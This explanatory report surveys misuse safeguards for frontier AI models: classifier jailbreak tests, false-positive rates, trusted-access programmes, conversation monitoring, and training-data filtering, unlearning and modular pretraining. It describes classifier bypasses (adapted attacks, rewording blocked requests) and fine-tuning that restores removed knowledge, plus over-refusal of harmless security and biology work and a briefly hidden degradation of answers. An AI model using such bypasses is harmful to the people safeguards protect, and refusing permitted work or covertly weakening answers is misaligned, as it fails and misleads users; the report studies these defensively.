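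Another outside tester, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It spent five days adapting a method that had worked on an earlier version of the safeguards. These results fit what Anthropic has said it expected, which is that the classifiers would hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. The classifiers should therefore stop casual misuse, but they alone would not stop a patient, well-funded group. Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely, which is one reason it keeps records of Fable traffic for 30 days.

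How much a jailbreak matters also depends on what it lets an attacker do. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale that scores the ability an attacker gains, the number of tasks the method works on, the effort needed to use it and how easy it is to find. If the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

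### How many harmless requests does Fable block?

Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes fallbacks that stopped real misuse, so it is an upper limit on disruption rather than a false-positive rate. The figure is also an average over all users, so a virologist could have seen a fallback in almost every session even though people who use Fable to edit letters may never see one.

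Security researchers complained within days. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team found that Fable refused even to read a blog post with some connection to cybersecurity (Bai, 2026, *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*). Matt Suiche, another security specialist, thought the classifiers simply reacted to keywords, whereas 10a Labs found that they recognise the pattern of an attack. Both could be true despite the apparent conflict, because a classifier that can recognise an attack will also block requests based on little more than their subject if its safety margin is wide enough.

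Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks three times. In August it rewrote the rules for which biology requests the classifier should block, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent in the company's testing. The update mainly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

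Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with 60 per cent fewer false positives in cybersecurity. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes the company as saying this was partly because users were now allowed to search for software flaws. Some of the improvement therefore came from a more permissive policy rather than from a more accurate classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 adds that the company chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. The safeguards still blocked more than those on Opus 5.

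Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that it still shares its underlying model with Mythos. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1 and considers the safeguards equally robust. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research and high-risk security work such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems to find weaknesses.

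| Release (2026) | Anthropic's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Under 5% of sessions | All fallbacks, correct ones included |
| Biology update, August | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks |
| Fable 5.1, September | 60% fewer | False positives in cybersecurity |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 55% fewer than Fable 5.1 | All blocks (cybersecurity down about 60%, biology about 40%) |

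All these figures are Anthropic's own. The two 60 per cent reductions in cybersecurity can't be multiplied to give an 84 per cent fall in false positives, because the first figure counts only false positives and the second counts all blocks. A fall in blocks could also mean that more harmful requests are getting through, so it is an improvement only if Anthropic is right that the safeguards are as strong as before. None of the figures shows what share of a security engineer's or biologist's harmless requests Fable still blocks, which is what those users would most want to know.

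Outside the restricted fields, the safeguards seem to reduce performance very little. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work done with software tools, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page. Inside those fields, the reduction depends on the fallback model. Blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5 and blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5.

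### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 launched with one restriction that users could not see. It applied to requests about developing frontier AI, such as building the systems that train a large model or designing AI chips. Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

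Anthropic worried that Fable would help other developers build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the companies it worried about most were also the most willing to break them.

Anthropic said it hid the restriction because users can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. Willison (2026) reproduced the statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Visible safeguards also tend to block more harmless work. Suppose Anthropic wants to stop another company from getting help with training a model on 10,000 chips, but not a student who is using eight. If the company sees a notice each time the classifier blocks it, it can reword the question until the notice disappears, perhaps by describing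 the work as a student project. The classifier then has to block questions that sound like the student's as well. Without a notice, the company may never learn that it needs to reword anything, so the classifier can target a much narrower set of requests.

If a limit is hidden, a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model failed or Anthropic weakened it. A researcher could lose days to bad code or publish a test that understates what Fable can do. Bai quotes AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the practice unacceptable, and former White House adviser Dean Ball, who called it "secret sabotage".

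Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself because it would widen the gap between Anthropic and everyone else. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he argued that if the aim was to slow self-improving AI, the company with the best model should stop using it for AI research and let others have it. That would remove Anthropic's advantage but would not address its worry about developers with weaker safeguards.

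On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests did. It revised the *System Card* on 11 June. The restriction remained, though Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, would have preferred Anthropic to drop it.

Anthropic was probably right that a hidden safeguard can block harmless work less often, but it would have been hard for anyone else to check this claim. When the security researchers complained in June about mistaken blocks they could see, the public learned where Fable's classifiers were too strict. A hidden safeguard could appear to have very few false positives even if it had many, because users who do not know it has affected them cannot report its mistakes.

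## How do developers decide whom to trust with the fuller version?

A classifier cannot check a user's identity or permission, so OpenAI and Anthropic each run a trusted access programme, which gives vetted people or organisations abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. In early 2026, OpenAI invited applications and checked identities, while Anthropic drew up a short list of organisations itself. By the autumn, the two programmes had become much more alike.

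### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals who proved their identity got fewer refusals, and a few organisations could use more permissive models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also added higher tiers, whose members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promises "clear, objective criteria" for access, arguing that nobody should centrally decide who gets to defend themselves. But it at first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organisations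 and researchers. The first members it named, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), were mostly big banks and technology companies.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more willing than GPT-5.5, not more skilled. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the difference using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites:

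- Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw.
- GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on, but would not try it on a live website.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to attack the live site and showed that it worked by breaking into a test machine.

The last request gave the site's address but no evidence that the user owned it. OpenAI relied on what it already knew about the user and on monitoring what the user did next.

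In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Leading models had often refused many defenders' requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Blue removed the separate cybersecurity filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work.

Removing the filters barely changed how often GPT-5.6 Sol completed the riskiest requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test using requests such as getting around logins and combining several exploits. Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue, because the model itself had learned to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent, up from 57.3 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI wrote the test, which measures how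 often a model goes along with a request, not whether its answers work. The results show why OpenAI trains a separate model for its top tier, whereas Anthropic can turn Fable into Mythos by lifting safeguards.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write it, but GPT-5.6 Sol refused even with Blue.

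By late November OpenAI had extended the tiers to its GPT-6 models.

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| Typical work | Reviewing and patching code | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Penetration testing, developing exploits with permission |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
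| GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

A Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from the newer GPT-6.2 Sol, so the same vetting gives access to less as the models improve. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects, and users of OpenAI's Codex app then have to turn it on before making a request. This applies the principle of least privilege to people, since a security engineer who is only drafting a report still works under the standard safeguards. Some blocks remain even for Red customers, and a commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

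### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations in April under Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. By June, the organisations had used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for organisations where a breach of their software would be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

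This makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with a few licences. But Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how consistently the company applied the test. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were given access. The test also leaves out most defenders. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools.

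A short list is easier to police than a long one. Suppose, hypothetically, that each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing its access or letting an attacker take it over, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such case in a year is 5 per cent with 50 members, 18 per cent with 200 and over 99 per cent with 5,000 (1 − 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>). This example understates the risk for Glasswing, since a member may have hundreds of employees with access. It also ignores how much damage each case would do, and most of OpenAI's individual users had access to less dangerous capabilities than Glasswing's partners. But a developer with thousands of members in its programme has to assume that some will misuse their access or lose it to an attacker, and it needs a way to detect those cases.

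Anthropic also has an open application route, the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes an earlier version with one level of access, which covered only Opus and Sonnet, both weaker than Mythos. Anthropic could lift blocks on high-risk dual-use work for approved customers, but they could not use the ordinary application to unblock prohibited work such as writing ransomware. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers and added Mythos, starting with Mythos 5.1, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. Customers on any paid plan can apply. Those who don't can still use Anthropic's public models to review code, find flaws in their own source code and sort through security alerts, but classifiers may interrupt work such as analysing malware.

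Anthropic now takes applications for Mythos, while OpenAI reserves its strongest security models for approved organisations. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted OpenAI's thousands of verified users with the about 40 organisations that had access to Mythos.

### Sharing results instead of the model

Both companies also reach defenders they have not vetted themselves. For example, a small hospital could hire a security company that uses Mythos to scan the hospital's software, and receive a list of suggested repairs. The hospital's staff could not ask Mythos for an exploit because they would have no direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. Anthropic's own scanning product, Claude Security, has worked this way since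 August, and a person must approve each repair.

OpenAI has a similar programme with consultancies and security vendors such as Accenture and CrowdStrike. Partners do not pass their access on to customers, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). This reduces the number of people who can steer the model, but a dishonest customer can still use a list of repairs to find flaws in software that belongs to someone else. Anthropic limits Claude Security to code that the customer owns.

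### Why biology needs more than an identity check

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Before approving an institution, OpenAI considers its biosafety and security controls and the research it intends to do. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons and monitors for abuse.

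Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, reported that the first participants had enrolled. They used Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development, while its other safeguards stayed in place. Anthropic then offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. By November, life scientists could apply for the advanced abilities of Mythos 5.2.

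An institution's controls matter because an honest biologist can still cause a disaster by accident. Stanford's *APB Charge 2024*, which sets out the duties of a university biosafety panel, describes four biosafety levels, each with working methods, equipment and facilities suited to the danger of the material. A passport confirms a researcher's identity but doesn't show whether their laboratory can contain a virus. The AI developer can't check that itself, so it depends on people at the institution who can.

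NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has listed controls that an institution might need to earn a biosecurity seal of approval. They include a body to enforce the rules, training for people who work with especially dangerous pathogens, and a committee that reviews risky experiments before they start. Such a committee can object to a project even when a legitimate scientist proposes it in good faith. Nobody can consent on behalf of everyone an escaped pathogen might infect, the way the owner of a computer network can authorise an attack on it.

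The drawback is that capable researchers outside large institutions may not qualify. Excluding them is easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity, where volunteers working alone maintain some of the most widely used software.

### What identity checks can and cannot show

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security specialist, compares Anthropic's programme to banks' checks on their customers. A bank confirms who the customer is, works out what their normal activity looks like, and watches higher-risk customers more closely. The identity check is only the first stage, and it can't predict what a correctly identified person will do later.

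Identity checks deter misuse because a user who has shown a passport is easier to ban or prosecute, and will find it harder to return under a new name after a ban. The checks protect much less against someone who takes over an approved account. OpenAI therefore requires individual Blue users to have a physical security key, a small sign-in device holding a secret that cannot be copied to another device. Password sign-in no longer works, so a thief who tricks a user into revealing a password cannot sign in with it. OpenAI can withdraw access if the user turns these protections off.

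None of this stops users from deliberately handing over access or running a criminal's requests themselves. OpenAI bans sharing and resale, but the ban works only if the company can detect violations. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts requests only from internet addresses registered in advance, which makes casual sharing harder.

The checks can fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. When the customer is an organisation, the developer also depends on that organisation's controls, since it decides which employees get access. Outsiders have already used Mythos Preview without permission through a contractor.

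### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Developers monitor how approved customers use a model, but many businesses paid for zero data retention, which prevented much of this monitoring. Under this arrangement, the provider agrees to keep no record of a customer's prompts and answers. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic kept the classifiers' results, but the company could not go back and read several conversations together.

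Some attacks are visible only in that wider view. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question could be innocent, but together they look like preparation for an attack. An attacker might also send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through.

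From 9 June, Anthropic required businesses using Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says staff cannot read them by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

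Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its clients and change its contracts. Strict rules govern who may read some records, such as confidential legal advice and reports on drug safety. Anthropic had expected objections. Axios quotes an August risk report in which the company said the rule posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt it too.

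OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in requiring data retention, and on 19 August it previewed a system that would let customers keep zero data retention. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic backed away from its requirement after pressure from businesses, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic announced its own alternative and let eligible customers use Fable without retention in the meantime.

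### Monitoring data that the customer holds

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards both keep conversations in storage that the customer controls, such as its own account with Amazon or Microsoft. The developer's software looks for patterns across the conversations, but the developer's staff don't read them.

Developers' systems differ in what happens after an alert. In OpenAI's system, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can investigate its own records and choose to share some of them in an appeal. The one exception to the privacy rule is that OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse and has people review them.

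Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes software that checks a rolling window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen login details. Alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, so nobody at Anthropic has to review them. Anthropic says elsewhere that the system lets it respond to misuse, but neither account explains how much the company learns from an alert. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers now have to provide the staff to handle alerts.

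| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing with zero retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the conversations | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| Who can investigate an alert | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer (OpenAI sees category and severity) | The customer |
| Position in late November 2026 | Default for Mythos | Available to approved customers | Not yet broadly available |

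Customer-held monitoring should work well when the customer is a victim. If someone steals an employee's login and uses it to plan attacks, the employer will want to know and is well placed to investigate. The monitoring works much less well if the customer is the attacker, or if the person misusing the model also handles the alerts. Under Anthropic's original rule, reviewers outside the customer's organisation could read the conversation and judge it themselves.

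OpenAI can still take some action against a dishonest customer, but it has little evidence to go on. A report of severe cyber activity could describe a criminal or a penetration tester doing the job OpenAI approved. False alarms usually outnumber real misuse, so an alert alone is a poor reason to close an account. An honest customer can clear up a false alarm by sharing its records, but a dishonest one has good reason to withhold them.

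Separate storage could also make it harder to recognise an attack spread across several customers. Suppose an attacker uses stolen accounts at three companies, one to find a flaw, another to write an exploit and a third to plan the theft. Software that compared the records of all three could still detect the attack, but the investigators at each company would see only their own part.

OpenAI's system is now in use and listed among its data controls. Customers who want GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must set it up. OpenAI has reserved the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice. In one variant, OpenAI stores encrypted conversations itself and bars human review unless the law requires it. In another, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read conversations that classifiers have flagged.

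Anthropic planned to make its system broadly available in the autumn and was admitting eligible customers in phases, but in late November it still described the system as unavailable for Mythos 5.2. Until the system is available for that model, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already have zero data retention can keep that arrangement. An earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, had excluded such customers from the programme. Some customers can therefore currently use Anthropic's most capable security model with reduced safeguards and without the 30 days of records that the company had called essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

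## Can dangerous knowledge or functions be left out of the model itself?

Classifiers and refusal training offer little protection once outsiders have a model's weights, as they do with any open-weight model. A more ambitious approach is to keep dangerous abilities out of the weights.

Developers can try this at three stages:

- Before training, they can filter the data, which means removing text that teaches the dangerous subject.
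- During training, they can steer what the model learns about the subject into a small group of weights, then delete that group. Researchers call this knowledge localisation.
- After training, they can alter the finished model so that it does badly on the subject. The usual name for this is unlearning.

Unlearning is the cheapest of the three methods because it works on an existing model. Filtering and localisation require training a model from scratch, so the developer has to choose the forbidden subjects before training starts.

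### Suppressing an ability after training

Meta tried a simple form of suppression in June 2024, when it published the weights of Chameleon. It had trained the model to produce both text and images but released a version that could produce only text, citing remaining risks. The weights still held most of what the model had learned about making images. The following month, outside researchers released Anole, a version of Chameleon that could make images again. They had retrained fewer than 40 million of its 7 billion parameters on about 6,000 images. Free image generators were already common, so restoring this function added little risk, but the same weakness would matter much more in a model that could help design a weapon.

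Unlearning changes a model's internal activity rather than just blocking its outputs. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces scrambled activity, while activity on other subjects stays the same. Another, circuit breaking, pushes the activity caused by harmful text away from its original pattern. After either treatment, a model can appear to lack the unwanted knowledge in ordinary tests.

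O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer. A step is one update to the weights, made after the model has processed a batch of examples. The suppressed knowledge also came back quickly when the researchers fine-tuned circuit-broken models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, so a company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could undo the safeguard without noticing.

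The likely reason is that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it has learned and leaves the knowledge in place. If so, the most reliable way to keep knowledge out of a model is to exclude it from the training data.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on biology relevant to weapons. Their filter had two stages:

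1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data, and over 90 per cent passed at this stage.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and judged whether they covered the dangerous subjects or only shared some vocabulary with them.

Searching for words takes much less computing than having an AI system read everything, and the classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document that matched the blocklist. This removed about 8 per cent of documents from the main part of training and 9 per cent from a shorter final part. A milder version used the classifier in the final part and removed about 5 per cent of the documents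 there.

The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in their data and safeguards. The researchers tested them with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46 per cent just by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a second format in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. The researchers saw no loss on tests of unrelated subjects such as law, history and everyday reasoning.

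The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by the best earlier methods, including unlearning. The researchers tested this by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects.

The protection looks much weaker when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker could reverse it for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing, since WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. This argument is reasonable for knowledge that only a few specialists have, but much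 weaker for public material, which includes most of what a filter removes from web data.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard on their own but easy with a summary of a particular scientific paper. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models answered well. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up what it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the uplift would be limited. That is true of a single fact, but a model might still help someone understand or combine several difficult papers.

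Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it less able to use dangerous text in the prompt. The two methods together resisted most attacks better than either alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied dangerous text in the prompt.

For a closed model, this weakness could be useful. A developer could offer everyone the same filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive papers only for vetted virologists. The developer could then withdraw a user's access by disconnecting the database.

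Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to explain a laboratory technique, but can learn to be abusive from almost any large collection of human writing. O'Brien's team also tried teaching models false biology, hoping to make the truth harder to relearn. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and sometimes the models' scores on the dangerous subjects went up.

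### Filtering words instead of documents

When a document contains both useful text and dangerous passages, a filter that removes whole documents either discards the useful text or leaves the dangerous passages in. Models can learn even from short passages. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but the model learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens in the training data. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the rest of biology. In one version, the model could read the medical words in a document but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also replaced those words, so the model never saw them.

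When the medical words in its training data were replaced, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents had a far smaller effect, with the model matching an ordinary one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than ordinary models in biology and no worse in subjects further from medicine.

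Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical knowledge with their placeholder method made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the filtered model refused twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. It could apparently learn to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. But it was poor at telling branches of medicine apart, so a developer could not easily have it refuse questions on one branch and answer those on another.

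The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger systems. But 1.8 billion parameters is small by current standards, and a filter for weapons knowledge would have to find text that is rarer and harder to recognize than medical writing.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

All filters depend on the training data being labelled correctly. The model still learns from any hazardous document the classifier misses, and making the classifier stricter discards more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* that caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

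Knowledge localisation is meant to tolerate such mistakes. It builds on gradient routing, a 2024 technique that controls which weights learn from which examples. A gradient is a calculation of how changing each weight would affect the model's errors, and training software uses it to update the weights. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking and used it to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. It works as follows:

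1. The researchers reserve a small part of each layer of the model for biology. This is one of the layer's 32 attention heads, which relate words in a text to each other, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process the results.
2. They label the biology articles and a random tenth of the other articles. The rest stay unlabelled, as most text would if nobody were sure of its subject.
3. When the model trains on a biology article, all of it helps to predict the text. The software then cancels the updates to every weight outside the reserved part, so only that part learns from the article.
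4. When the model trains on an article labelled as something else, the software switches the reserved part off. The rest of the model learns to work without it.
5. Unlabelled articles train the whole model in the usual way.
6. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, which deletes most of what the model learned about biology.

In practice, the reserved part absorbs much of the biology in unlabelled articles, which reduces the serious gap that the fifth step seems to leave. Once that part has become good at biology, training on more biology text mostly changes the weights there, even when the text has no label.

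Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, what remained had learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the model as its size increased, but the largest model in this test had only 64 million parameters.

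In the Wikipedia experiment, the team compared the method with RMU and two filters. They fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model from which no biology had been removed.

| How the researchers removed biology | Steps to relearn it | Biology text used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million tokens |
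| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million tokens |

Selective gradient masking lasted seven times as long as unlearning, but no longer than the stricter filter. The model kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than it did with that filter. Masking slowed its learning of general knowledge by about 6 per cent. The Wikipedia model had 254 million parameters, too few for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so the researchers could measure only how well it predicted text. They expect that, like a filtered model, it could still use dangerous information in a prompt.

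### Switching modules on for particular users

Localisation produces two models from one training run, a full one before the deletion and a restricted one after it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several subjects. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to a shared core. When the model trains on virology papers, every batch updates the virology module, but only some batches update the core. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off for a particular customer.

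The team trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language, Lisp. Each module can be switched on or off, which gives 16 combinations. A vaccine laboratory, for example, could have virology on and cybersecurity off. Producing all 16 versions by filtering would take 16 separate training runs, whereas GRAM took about as much computing as one. Switching on all four modules at once did not make any of them noticeably worse.

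GRAM came close to matching separately filtered models, and in tests up to 5 billion parameters, the gap in performance between removed and retained subjects grew as models got larger. GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half the data. In that test, the GRAM model with its module switched off predicted text on a removed subject as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85 per cent of the way through. The 60 per cent figure is still high partly because much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is knowing ordinary English and how scientists write.

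The fine-tuning test was mild because Roland and colleagues gave their simulated attacker only about half a million tokens on each removed subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover some of the ability. They also haven't tested the effect of training the finished model to follow instructions, which could blur the boundary between the core and the modules.

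If the method works in large models, it could improve on the arrangement used for Fable and Mythos, two services that share the same weights and are separated by classifiers. A jailbreak that gets past a classifier cannot use a module that is switched off. The developer would still have to protect the modules, because someone who stole the complete set of weights could switch them all on. For an open release, the developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights.

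Several other projects also control which parts of a model a user can reach, but for different purposes. *FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, aims to respect the wishes of organisations that own private data. Each organisation trains an expert, a separate part of a larger model, without sharing its data. Whoever runs the combined model can include or exclude each expert without further training. In tests of models with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks, adding the outside experts to a model trained on public data improved results by an average of 41 per cent. Excluding an expert removes what it contributed, but the public part of the model may have learned about the same subject elsewhere.

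Permissioned language models are meant for organisations whose staff are allowed to see different records. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) describes PermLLM, which fine-tunes models on data divided by field, such as finance and healthcare. These divisions are too broad for many workplaces. A hospital might want a nurse and a billing clerk to see different parts of the same patient's file, but the whole file would fall under healthcare.

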